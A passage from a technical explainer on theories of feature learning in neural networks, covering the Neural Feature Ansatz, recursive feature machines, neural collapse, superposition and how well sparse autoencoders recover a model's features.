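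A counting argument explains the formula. Within each class, synonyms are equally frequent, while groups with different meanings usually aren't, so a learner can recognise synonyms by their frequencies. With v symbols per level, a group's frequency in a class has a relative deviation from the average of about √(mv/mᴸ), and the relative sampling error with n examples is about √(n_c·mv/n), where n_c is the number of classes. The two are equal when n = n_c·mᴸ, and in the example both are then about 35%. Cagnetta and colleagues also showed that, in a simplified network that takes only one group as input, a single gradient step on about this many examples gives synonyms the same hidden representation.

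The trained networks did something similar at every level. When Cagnetta and colleagues swapped lowest-level synonyms in the input, activations from the second layer onwards barely changed. Swaps one level up had little effect on activations from the third layer onwards, and so on. The networks therefore treat each group as a single symbol, which shortens the problem from eight symbols to four, then two, then one.

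They also built a version of the grammar in which every group is equally common in every class. Deep networks did little better than guessing on this version in most cases, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. This is the strongest evidence that a hierarchy in the data doesn't help by itself, and it is consistent with Neural LoFi's failure on isolated products.

For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, and estimated that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks do need a number in this range. However, nobody has measured how many levels or synonyms photographs have, and the estimate grows 27-fold as the assumed number of synonyms rises from 5 to 15.

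### How layers share the work

A different kind of theory ignores what the features are and asks how much each layer contributes. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) measure how well a layer separates the classes by

D = ln(variance within classes / variance between class averages)

A lower D means tighter, more distinct classes. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, each class shrinks almost to a point. If the ratio falls from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1, each of the three layers reduces D by ln 2, or 0.69. He and Su had earlier found such equal steps in many well-trained networks. Shi and colleagues showed that the same network can also produce very unequal steps, depending on the training settings.

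They model the network as a row of blocks joined by springs. One end is fixed, and a force pulls the other end towards a target. Each spring's stretch represents the separation that one layer adds. Friction represents the nonlinearity, and random shaking represents training noise, which can come from small batches or from dropout (switching off random units).

Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. With friction but no shaking, each spring stretches more than the one before it by μ/k, where μ is the friction against movement towards the target and k the stiffness. Strong shaking also moves blocks backwards, and the difference becomes (μ − μ′)/2k, where μ′ is the friction against backward movement. For eight springs with a total stretch of 8, k = 1, μ = 0.2 and μ′ = 0.4, the formulas give:

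| Condition | First spring | Last spring |
|---|---|---|
| No friction or shaking | 1 | 1 |
| Friction, no shaking | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Friction, strong shaking | 1.35 | 0.65 |

A project page from the University of Basel describes the same effect in a folding ruler. When someone pulls one end slowly, the segments near the hand open and the far ones stay almost shut, but if they shake the ruler while pulling, the segments open evenly.

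Networks trained on handwritten digits followed this pattern. Shi and colleagues varied the nonlinearity, from a purely linear network to ReLU, and four sources of noise: corrupted data, learning rate, dropout and batch size. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, most of the separation happened in the last layers, much as it does in a lazy network. More noise from any of the four sources shifted the separation towards the early layers. Test accuracy was highest when all layers contributed equally to the separation. Adding noise to the training of a convolutional network made its layers' contributions more equal and improved its accuracy.

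It's less clear that the even split causes the better accuracy, since noise such as dropout can reduce overfitting in other ways. The frictions are also an analogy, and nobody has derived their values from a network's equations. The theory so far covers only networks whose inner layers are alike.

### Where the theories agree

All three theories describe layers that discard differences irrelevant to the label. Neural LoFi drops directions, the networks in the random hierarchy model merge synonyms, and class separation measures the result directly. In all three, a deep network with mostly fixed layers wastes its depth. Only Neural LoFi and the random hierarchy model require intermediate features to correlate with the labels, because the spring model contains no data.

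Neural LoFi and the spring model differ on the order in which layers learn. Neural LoFi finishes each layer before starting the next one up. In the spring model, the force acts on the last block, and when friction is high and noise is low, the last layers learn fastest. Shi and colleagues observed this in networks whose layers were all trained together, so the strict bottom-up order of Neural LoFi is probably a simplification.

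Each theory also leaves out something important about real tasks. Neural LoFi doesn't yet cover attention, repeated passes over the data, or interactions among more than two features at a time. The random hierarchy model has no noise or ambiguity, and its rules are all equally common, unlike the words and shapes in real data. The spring model can describe how much a layer improves the separation of the classes, but not whether the layer detects edges or faces.

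### Layers in real vision networks

The evidence for the progression from edges to parts and objects, described in the first section, comes from studies that visualise what units in trained image networks respond to. Dandi and colleagues also cite transfer experiments in which features were more general in early layers and more specific to the task in later ones.

Neural LoFi reproduces some of this. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional version produced a colour-sensitive filter first and then filters for local contrast and edges. In deeper layers, the feature with the same number responded to fewer, more structured patterns. A fully connected version trained to detect high cheekbones in photographs of faces relied more on the cheek area and less on the chin with each layer. When trained to detect smiles, it relied on the mouth and jaw in every layer.

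The edge filters are weak evidence for the theory, because methods that learn from natural images without labels also produce them. The increasing selectivity is stronger evidence, but it is based on a few example images and features.

Measurements across whole layers are harder to interpret. Cagnetta and colleagues list studies in which deeper layers carried less information about the input, occupied fewer dimensions, or reacted less to small distortions of the image. They warn that the information measure is ill-defined when a network's activations are a deterministic function of the input, and that estimates of dimension can behave counterintuitively. Their test, which swaps synonyms, avoids both problems, but it requires a list of the interchangeable parts of an input, and no such list exists for photographs.

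## Is there a formula for the features of a trained layer?

The theories so far derive features from the training process, which requires simplifying the data, the network or the training. Another approach looks for equations that the weights of trained networks satisfy. The best-known candidate is the Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA), which relates a layer's weights to the directions that most affect the network's output. (An ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer.) The NFA fits many real networks closely and also gives other kinds of model a way to learn features, but researchers have built networks that violate it. An exact equation holds for networks trained to convergence with a penalty on large weights. The last hidden layer of a classifier often follows a separate pattern called neural collapse.

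### Two matrices

The NFA compares two matrices that describe directions in a layer's input, which for a hidden layer is the output of the layer below. The first is the Gram matrix of the layer's weights, WᵀW. For a unit vector v, vᵀWᵀWv equals |Wv|², the squared size of the layer's response to v before the nonlinearity.

The second is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP:

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

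Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists the slopes of the network's output with respect to the layer's inputs at training example i. The number vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared slope of the output along v. The leading eigenvectors of the AGOP are therefore the directions in which a small change to the input changes the output most.

One example is the product of two signs, f = x₁x₂, with 98 irrelevant inputs added. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). Since x₁² = x₂² = 1 and x₁x₂ averages to zero, the AGOP has 1 in its first two diagonal entries and 0 everywhere else. It therefore identifies the two inputs that matter, although neither correlates with the label on its own.

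Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the two matrices are proportional in every layer of a trained network. Later papers allow a power s:

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)ˢ

If this is right, a trained layer responds most strongly to the directions that most influence the output.

### Linear networks, where the formula is exact

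The reason for the power is easiest to see in a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Theorists call it balanced if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. The earlier deep linear network whose weights p and q start equal is the simplest case, and as there, gradient descent with very small steps preserves the balance. The slopes of a linear network are the same at every input, so

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

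The Gram matrix of the first layer is therefore the square root of the AGOP. Suppose the overall map W₂W₁ has singular values 4 and 1, so it stretches one direction by 4 and a perpendicular one by 1. In a balanced network, each layer contributes the square root of each stretch.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch by the whole network | 4 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue of the AGOP | 16 | 1 |
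| Stretch by the first layer | 2 | 1 |
| Eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ | 4 | 1 |

With four layers, each would stretch the first direction by only 1.41, and the Gram matrix would have eigenvalues 2 and 1, the fourth roots of 16 and 1. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that a balanced linear network with L layers has W₁ᵀW₁ = (AGOP)^(1/L) throughout training, so no single power works at every depth, even for networks this simple.

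Real networks don't start out balanced, but weight decay, a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every step, gradually removes the imbalance. The imbalance decays as e^(−2λt), where λ is the strength of the penalty, so with λ = 0.01 it falls to 1% of its initial size by about t = 230. Tansley and colleagues used this known result to prove that the formula becomes exact in the limit of long training.

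They checked this on a network with five linear layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are exactly proportional. The similarity rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 after. High values are hard to interpret without the pre-training baseline, because neither matrix can have negative eigenvalues, so their similarity can't be negative and can be high before the network has learned anything.

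### How well it fits real networks

In the original experiments, which included baselines, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 121 tables, and other networks on photographs of faces. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues adapted the formula to convolutional networks in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023). They took slopes with respect to small patches of the image, since each filter responds to only one patch at a time, and tested the adapted formula on downloaded models that other people had trained on ImageNet.

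| Network | Layers | Correlation of WᵀW with the AGOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 121 tables | All hidden layers | Median above 0.85 |
| Fully connected, four face-labelling tasks | First | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| AlexNet and VGG-13, ImageNet | Every convolutional layer | Above 0.9 |

In the experiments on tabular data, the trained Gram matrices correlated better with the AGOP than with their own values before training. In the ImageNet models, the correlation with the AGOP was higher after training than before. The match therefore comes mostly from training. UC San Diego, where several of the researchers work, reports in *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* that the formula also describes GPT-2, an early language model.

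The set-up for the tables, however, favoured the formula. Radhakrishnan and colleagues started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before computing the Gram matrices, which removed random numbers that would have spoiled the fit. The ImageNet models are better evidence because their training included complications such as data augmentation and nobody had chosen the settings to suit the formula.

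### Why the matrices align

By the chain rule, the AGOP equals WᵀKW, where K is the same kind of average, taken over slopes with respect to the layer's output before the nonlinearity. The weights therefore appear on both sides of the NFA. If K were the identity matrix, the two sides would match for any weights, so the match would show nothing about learning.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, tested whether this explains the correlations. Their target was a sum of five products of neighbouring variables, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x₅x₁. After training, K was far from the identity, but the correlation was still 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, the correlation fell to 0.53. So roughly half the correlation required no alignment, and the rest arose because training aligned the weights with K.

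The case of a single training example shows how gradient descent does this. Every step changes W by a column vector times xᵀ. If W starts at zero, it always has the form bxᵀ, so WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The output's gradient is Wᵀ times another column vector, so it is a multiple of x, and the AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ. With many examples, the argument no longer holds exactly, because the slopes differ between examples after the first step. Random initial weights also add a term to WᵀW that doesn't depend on the data. When Beaglehole and colleagues used only the changes in the weights since initialization, the correlation was close to 1 early in training, even in networks with large initial weights.

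### Recursive feature machines

Since the AGOP depends only on a function's slopes, we can compute it for a model that has no layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to let kernel methods, whose features are normally fixed, learn features from data. Their recursive feature machine (RFM) uses a kernel with an adjustable matrix M:

K(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

where γ is a positive constant. It works as follows:

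1. Set M to the identity matrix, so that all inputs count equally.
2. Fit the training data by ordinary kernel regression.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function and use it as the new M.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.

If the fitted function barely depends on an input, its entry in M is small, and the next round treats examples that differ only in that input as nearly identical. No step uses gradient descent on weights.

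The resulting features are much like those of neural networks. On 12 face-labelling tasks, the leading direction of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading direction of a trained network's first layer. A convolutional version by Beaglehole and colleagues learned edge detectors from photographs of house numbers, which suggests that learning edge detectors doesn't require anything specific to neural networks.

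RFMs also did well on the 121 tables:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| The same kernel with M fixed | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The fixed kernel was 4.4 points ahead of the neural network, and learning features added another 1.6, so most of the RFM's lead came from the kernel rather than the AGOP. The comparison dates from 2022 and doesn't include the foundation models that have since come to perform best on tabular data.

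### Modular addition

A more revealing test is addition modulo a prime, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 61 hours, 40 + 30 = 9. Neural networks that learn this task often show "grokking", which means they fit the training examples perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, then suddenly improve.

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found the same behaviour in RFMs. Each input has 122 entries, 61 for each of the two numbers being added, and a single 1 in each half marks the number. The RFM fitted its training data perfectly in every round. Its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then reached 100% a few rounds later.

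During this time, the matrix M gradually developed circulant blocks, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far M was from this pattern and found that it moved steadily closer in the early rounds, while accuracy and loss on new sums did not change. When they gave an ordinary kernel method random circulant features, it learned the task easily. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came from slow learning of features. Neural networks trained on the task also developed circulant patterns, and a later section explains the Fourier algorithm that such features make possible.

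Pasternak (2025) found in a master's thesis, *K-Inverse-RFM*, that RFMs do worse than networks on versions of the task where some training labels are wrong, some numbers are much more common than others, or the inputs encode the numbers in a more complicated way. Transforming the training labels closed some or all of the gap. Learning through the AGOP evidently doesn't fully replace what a network does, at least when the data are messy.

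### An exact equation at the end of training

None of this explains why the NFA should hold in general. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) looked for an equation that follows from the definition of training. They assumed weight decay, so training minimises the average loss plus (λ/2)|W|², where |W|² is the sum of the squared weights.

Let hᵢ be the layer's input for example i, and gᵢ the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output, Whᵢ. When training has converged, the total gradient for W is zero:

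λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ gives

λWᵀW + (1/n) Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ)hᵢᵀ = 0

By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which we can write as ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives the theorem, known as FACT:

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ (∇ₕℓᵢ)hᵢᵀ

The formula can be checked on a model with one weight, f = wx. With a single example x = 1, y = 1, half the squared error as the loss, and λ = 0.25, training ends at w = 0.8. The slope of the loss with respect to x is then (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.16, and dividing this by −λ = −0.25 gives 0.64, which is w².

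Unlike the NFA, FACT has no unknown power or constant, and it holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. But it requires weight decay, and it holds at every point where the gradient is zero, including useless ones. For example, a network whose weights are all zero satisfies it, since both sides are zero. So FACT is a condition the final weights must meet, but it can't by itself predict which features a network will learn.

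### Comparing the two formulas

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained five-layer ReLU networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. After training converged, WᵀW generally correlated more strongly with the FACT matrix than with the AGOP. This confirms that the networks were close enough to convergence for the theorem to apply. For most of the training on CIFAR-10, though, the FACT matrix correlated poorly with the weights before the correlation rose sharply to nearly 1, so the matrix is of little use for following features as they form.

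They also built an RFM that updates M with the FACT matrix instead of the AGOP, and compared the two on 120 tables. The FACT version averaged 85.22% accuracy, the AGOP version 85.10%, and the kernel without feature learning 83.71%. The 0.12-point difference between the FACT and AGOP versions is too small to favour either formula. Both versions also learned sparse parity with 50 inputs, four of them relevant, from 50,000 examples. A fixed kernel would need more than 100,000 just to halve its average error.

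At least for one common class of kernels, the updates are similar because both are sums of the same terms, one for each pair of training examples, and differ only in how they weight the pairs. Each weight measures how similar the two examples are. On modular addition, the two sets of weights were almost proportional (R² = 0.987). The NFA may therefore work because it approximates an exact condition, although this analysis covers kernel methods, not the networks the NFA was meant to describe.

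### Networks that violate the ansatz

The approximation can also fail almost completely. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a task with four inputs and the target

y = 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

The four inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0) in all but one in 100,000 examples, and take random values of 0, 1 or 2 in the rest. At (1, 1, 0, 0), the target's slope is 0.02 for x₁ and x₂ and zero for x₃ and x₄. If the network computes the target, its AGOP has entries of 0.0004 for the first two inputs and about 0.00002 for the other two.

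The weights show the opposite pattern. To get the rare examples right, the network has to represent x₃x₄, which needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times larger. Weight decay keeps the weights for x₁ and x₂ small because their coefficient is only 0.02. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the FACT matrix and below 0.068 for the AGOP. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that suitable versions of this task can make the AGOP's similarity as close to zero as we like, whatever the power s.

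Few real datasets consist almost entirely of one repeated example, but the NFA can fail on ordinary data as well. Tansley and colleagues consider y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over a square around zero. A network with two hidden units can compute this exactly, with the identity matrix as its weights, so WᵀW is also the identity. Each slope is 1 for half of the inputs, and both are 1 for a quarter of them. The AGOP is therefore

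| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Its eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and no positive power makes them equal, so the NFA is false for this network. The cosine similarity is still 0.89. Many of the correlations that support the NFA are in this range, so they don't rule out a systematic mismatch.

If we add a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and output weight zero, the function stays the same but WᵀW becomes exactly four times the AGOP, so the formula holds. Weight decay would eventually remove such a unit. Simon and colleagues describe the NFA as "heuristic and inexact", but often strikingly accurate for the leading eigenvectors, which seems a fair summary of the evidence.

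### The right directions with the wrong weights

Leading eigenvectors can also be right when the overall distribution of the weights is not. For example, a network that adds the outputs of two linear units, x₁ + 5x₂ and x₁ − 5x₂, computes 2x₁. Its AGOP contains only x₁, but 96% of the squared weight is on x₂, which cancels out in the sum.

In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, Kumar (2026) measured both quantities in "student" networks that learned to imitate a small "teacher" network. Kumar trained the students with a version of Muon, an optimiser whose steps stay the same length even when the gradient becomes small. In all 33 configurations, the loss went up and down for thousands of steps, while the leading directions of the student's AGOP matched the teacher's directions or kept moving towards them. The student's weights did not always concentrate in those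 directions.

As Kumar points out, this doesn't refute the NFA, because the comparison is with the teacher's directions, not the student's own AGOP. But testing directions and testing weights can lead to different conclusions about whether a network has learned the right features. The loss can be misleading too. Kumar proved that, for an infinitely wide ReLU network under certain conditions, the AGOP's leading directions match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1% of its starting value.

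### Neural collapse in the last layer

The last hidden layer of a classifier often follows a much more specific pattern. If training continues after the network has fitted its training data, the representations of all examples in a class gather around the class mean. The class means spread out as evenly as possible. They are all the same distance from their common centre, and the angle between any two, measured from that centre, is the same. Two class means lie on opposite sides of the centre, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

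This arrangement, a regular simplex, puts the classes as far apart as they can all be at once. For C unit vectors u₁ to u_C, the squared length of their sum can't be negative:

|u₁ + … + u_C|² = C + Σ uᵢ·uⱼ ≥ 0

where the sum on the right covers all ordered pairs of different vectors. There are C(C − 1) of these, so the average of uᵢ·uⱼ is at least −1/(C − 1). A regular simplex reaches this limit for every pair. With ten classes, the value is −1/9, an angle of about 96°.

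Simon and colleagues cite theoretical work that derives neural collapse for networks trained with a small amount of weight decay and cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. The usual proof treats the last layer's representations as numbers that training can set freely. Since examples in a class have the same label, the same representation is best for all of them, and the simplex keeps the classes apart with the smallest penalty on size. The theory predicts a different arrangement when the classes are unequal in size.

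The proof leaves out the inputs and nearly all of the network, so it can't explain how the earlier layers cause the collapse. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proposes that multiplication by the AGOP causes it. The AGOP has small eigenvalues along directions that vary within a class but don't affect the output. Suppose its eigenvalue is 1 along the direction that separates two classes and 0.01 along a direction that varies within them. Multiplying the data by the square root of the AGOP leaves the first direction unchanged and shrinks the second tenfold, so the variance within classes falls 100-fold relative to the variance between them.

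They tested this with a deep version of the RFM, in which each layer multiplies the data by the square root of an AGOP and then applies random, untrained units. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 18 layers produced nearly perfect neural collapse. The AGOP step caused all of the tightening within classes, and the random units partly undid it. In ordinary networks that started from small weights, most of the tightening came from the part of each weight matrix that WᵀW determines, and less came from the nonlinearity. So where the NFA holds, the AGOP accounts for most of the collapse in these networks too.

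Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose a hypothesis that they say might unify neural collapse and the NFA. It consists of six relations by which a layer's representations, weights and gradients align with each other during training. They expect power laws between the same quantities where these relations break down. In their theory, the alignment depends on a balance between noise in the gradients and the penalty on large weights.

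### What these formulas leave out

Even a perfect formula for WᵀW would not determine what a layer computes. The hidden layer of the product network has the weights (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its Gram matrix WᵀW is four times the identity, so the layer responds equally strongly to every direction. A layer with weights of ±√2 on x₁ alone and ±√2 on x₂ alone has the same Gram matrix, but it can't be used to compute the product. Each of its units depends on only one input, so any weighted sum of them is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, which can't equal x₁x₂.

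The formulas also don't explain why a direction matters. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79% accuracy. The AGOP showed that the network relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, but replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%. This is useful, and a later section covers monitors for language models that also use the AGOP. But the AGOP doesn't show whether the network responds to eye make-up, the shape of the eyes or something else that goes with lipstick in these photographs.

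In the first layer, people can display a direction as an image and guess what it represents. In a deeper layer, a direction is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, one for each activation, and the AGOP only ranks these directions by their influence. Neural collapse reveals even less about the features. In another experiment, the researchers put a gold star on every photograph of a truck and a black star on every photograph of a plane, and the network relied on the stars alone. If its last layer collapsed, the two classes would be on opposite sides of their centre, just as they would be in a network that had learned to recognise wings and wheels.

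Averaging over the data hides further detail. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, and the output depends on one of three directions, 120° apart, each for a third of the inputs. If the slopes have length 1, the AGOP is half the identity matrix. It is the same if the output depends on one of two perpendicular directions, each for half of the inputs. A 2×2 matrix has at most two perpendicular eigenvectors, so we can't tell from the AGOP that the layer uses three features.

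## How are features encoded in a large model's activations?

Many researchers think that each feature in a language model is a direction in activation space, and that a layer holds far more features than it has dimensions, much as the two-dimensional layer in the last example used three features. Directions describe many concepts well, but not all of them; the days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. Finding the directions is also hard, because the standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

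### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the word vectors that methods such as Word2Vec produce. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman", which suggests that one direction stands for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. These papers don't all mean the same thing by it. At least three claims are in circulation:

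- Representation: the activations h are a sum of feature vectors, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and aᵢ is its direction.
- Reading: a weighted sum of the activations, bᵢ·h, gives approximately zᵢ. Researchers call bᵢ a linear probe.
- Steering: adding a vector to h changes the model's behaviour as if the feature had become stronger.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show that representing a feature as a direction doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read it, and that the probe for a feature can point in a different direction from the feature itself. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). The probe for "cat" must have a dot product of 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction, so it has to be (1, −0.75). If we steer the model by adding this probe to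 the activations, we raise "cat" by 1.56 but also lower "happy" by 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) raises only "cat".

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction more generally. As in the product network, doubling an activation and halving the weights that read it leaves the model's function unchanged, but it doubles the feature vector's entry for that activation and halves the probe's. A probe and a steering vector are therefore different kinds of object, even though programs store both as lists of numbers. A good probe is thus not by itself evidence for a steering direction.

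A 2024 analysis by Park and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues review, shows that the claims coincide under a suitable definition of angle. However, the proof covers only the last layer, where the model multiplies the activations directly by a vector for each possible next word. It does not cover the middle layers, where steering sentiment, for example, works best.

The results also depend on which feature researchers look for. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained linear probes to read the board from its activations. Probes that labeled pieces "black" or "white" were right only 62% to 75% of the time, but probes that labeled them "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong feature. This makes it hard to refute the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features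 are directions, though the strong form, that all features are directions, is easier to test.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues' name for storing more features than dimensions is superposition. The smallest interesting case has three feature vectors of length 1, at 120° to each other in a plane:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read feature i, the network computes ReLU(aᵢ·h). The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and with either of the other two it is −0.5.

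| Active features | h | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. When two are active, the network still identifies both, but at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and none of them can be read.

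Superposition therefore pays only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the others. Two active features cause a squared error of 0.5 and three cause an error of 3, so the expected error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + 3p³ = 1.5p²(1 + p)

The network could instead give two features a dimension each and drop the third, always guessing its average. The error would then be p(1 − p). The triangle has a lower error whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.01, its error is 0.00015, compared with 0.0099 for dropping a feature. Without ReLU, the triangle would have an error of 0.5 even when only one feature is active, and dropping a feature would always be better.

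Elhage and colleagues found that a small network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. They gave the network two hidden dimensions and five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart, so each adds about 0.31 to the other's reading, but a negative bias can remove this interference before the ReLU. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

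Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more features. When k features are active at once, the total interference in a probe's reading stays below a tolerance ε if each feature contributes less than ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and Garg and colleagues use this to show that m features fit when d is on the order of k² log m. The number of dimensions needed therefore only doubles when m goes from a million to a trillion, but it quadruples when k doubles. They also prove that no arrangement can manage with far fewer dimensions, even if the probes have a bias and a nonlinearity. More elaborate decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, but a network's next layer has to extract features from its input in a single step.

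Lee and colleagues point out that, because of the same geometry, random directions are nearly perpendicular. This weakens a common kind of evidence, in which researchers sometimes report that the directions for unrelated concepts are perpendicular.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer stores features in superposition, its individual units respond to mixtures of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features from a large sample of activations. It has one hidden layer, which is much wider than the layer it studies:

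z = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The encoder E decides which of the m units are active for the activations h. Each unit has a direction dⱼ, and together these directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, the directions and the biases b and c to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over the sample. The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ means fewer active units and a worse reconstruction. The directions usually have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making z small and the directions long. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

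In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of a typical size on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The layer they studied has 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary had 32 times as many directions (73,728). They used 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and allowed between 80 and 320 active units per token.

A sparse autoencoder succeeds if the directions it learns are the ones the model uses. Low reconstruction loss and high sparsity are only indirect signs of this, but researchers rely on them because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

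### How sparsity can produce the wrong features

The penalty can favour wrong features even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a model has a direction p for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction q for the word "short". On "short", both are active with strength 1, so h = p + q. An SAE with the correct directions needs two units with a total activation of 2. An SAE that instead gives "short" the combined direction (p + q)/√2 reproduces h with a single activation of 1.41. Its unit for "starts with S" is then inactive on "short", although it is active on other words that start with S.

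This is called absorption, and it makes a unit an unreliable detector in a way you can't see from its typical examples. A related problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general unit with several narrower ones. Splitting isn't always an error, since a model may well make the narrower distinctions, such as between kinds of dog. But it makes the number of features an SAE finds depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

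### Do trained SAEs find real features?

Some individual results are impressive. Researchers found a unit in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model mention the bridge in its answers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) mentions practical uses such as debugging deployed models and finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

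Stecher and colleagues measured how much a model depends on such units. In a model with 160 million parameters, they replaced the activations of 51 long-lived units with their averages, across several layers at once. The loss rose by 0.90, so the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Replacing 49 shorter-lived units of similar breadth raised the loss by 0.57, and replacing 52 narrow ones had no measurable effect. In a model with 410 million parameters, replacing the long-lived units again raised the loss most (by 0.52), but replacing the narrow ones raised it more than replacing the broad, shorter-lived ones (0.24 against 0.14). The long-lived units clearly carry information that the model needs, but these results don't show that each one corresponds to a single feature.

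Korznikov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and generated activations with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 units and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK version recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent versions explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

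When some features were much rarer than others, as they seem to be in language, all four versions explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a similar gap in a real model. An SAE with 13 million features had units for some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street intersections there. This suggests that the model has at least a hundred times more features than the SAE, most of them too rare for an SAE to find.

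On Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts were random and stayed fixed, or nearly fixed, during training.

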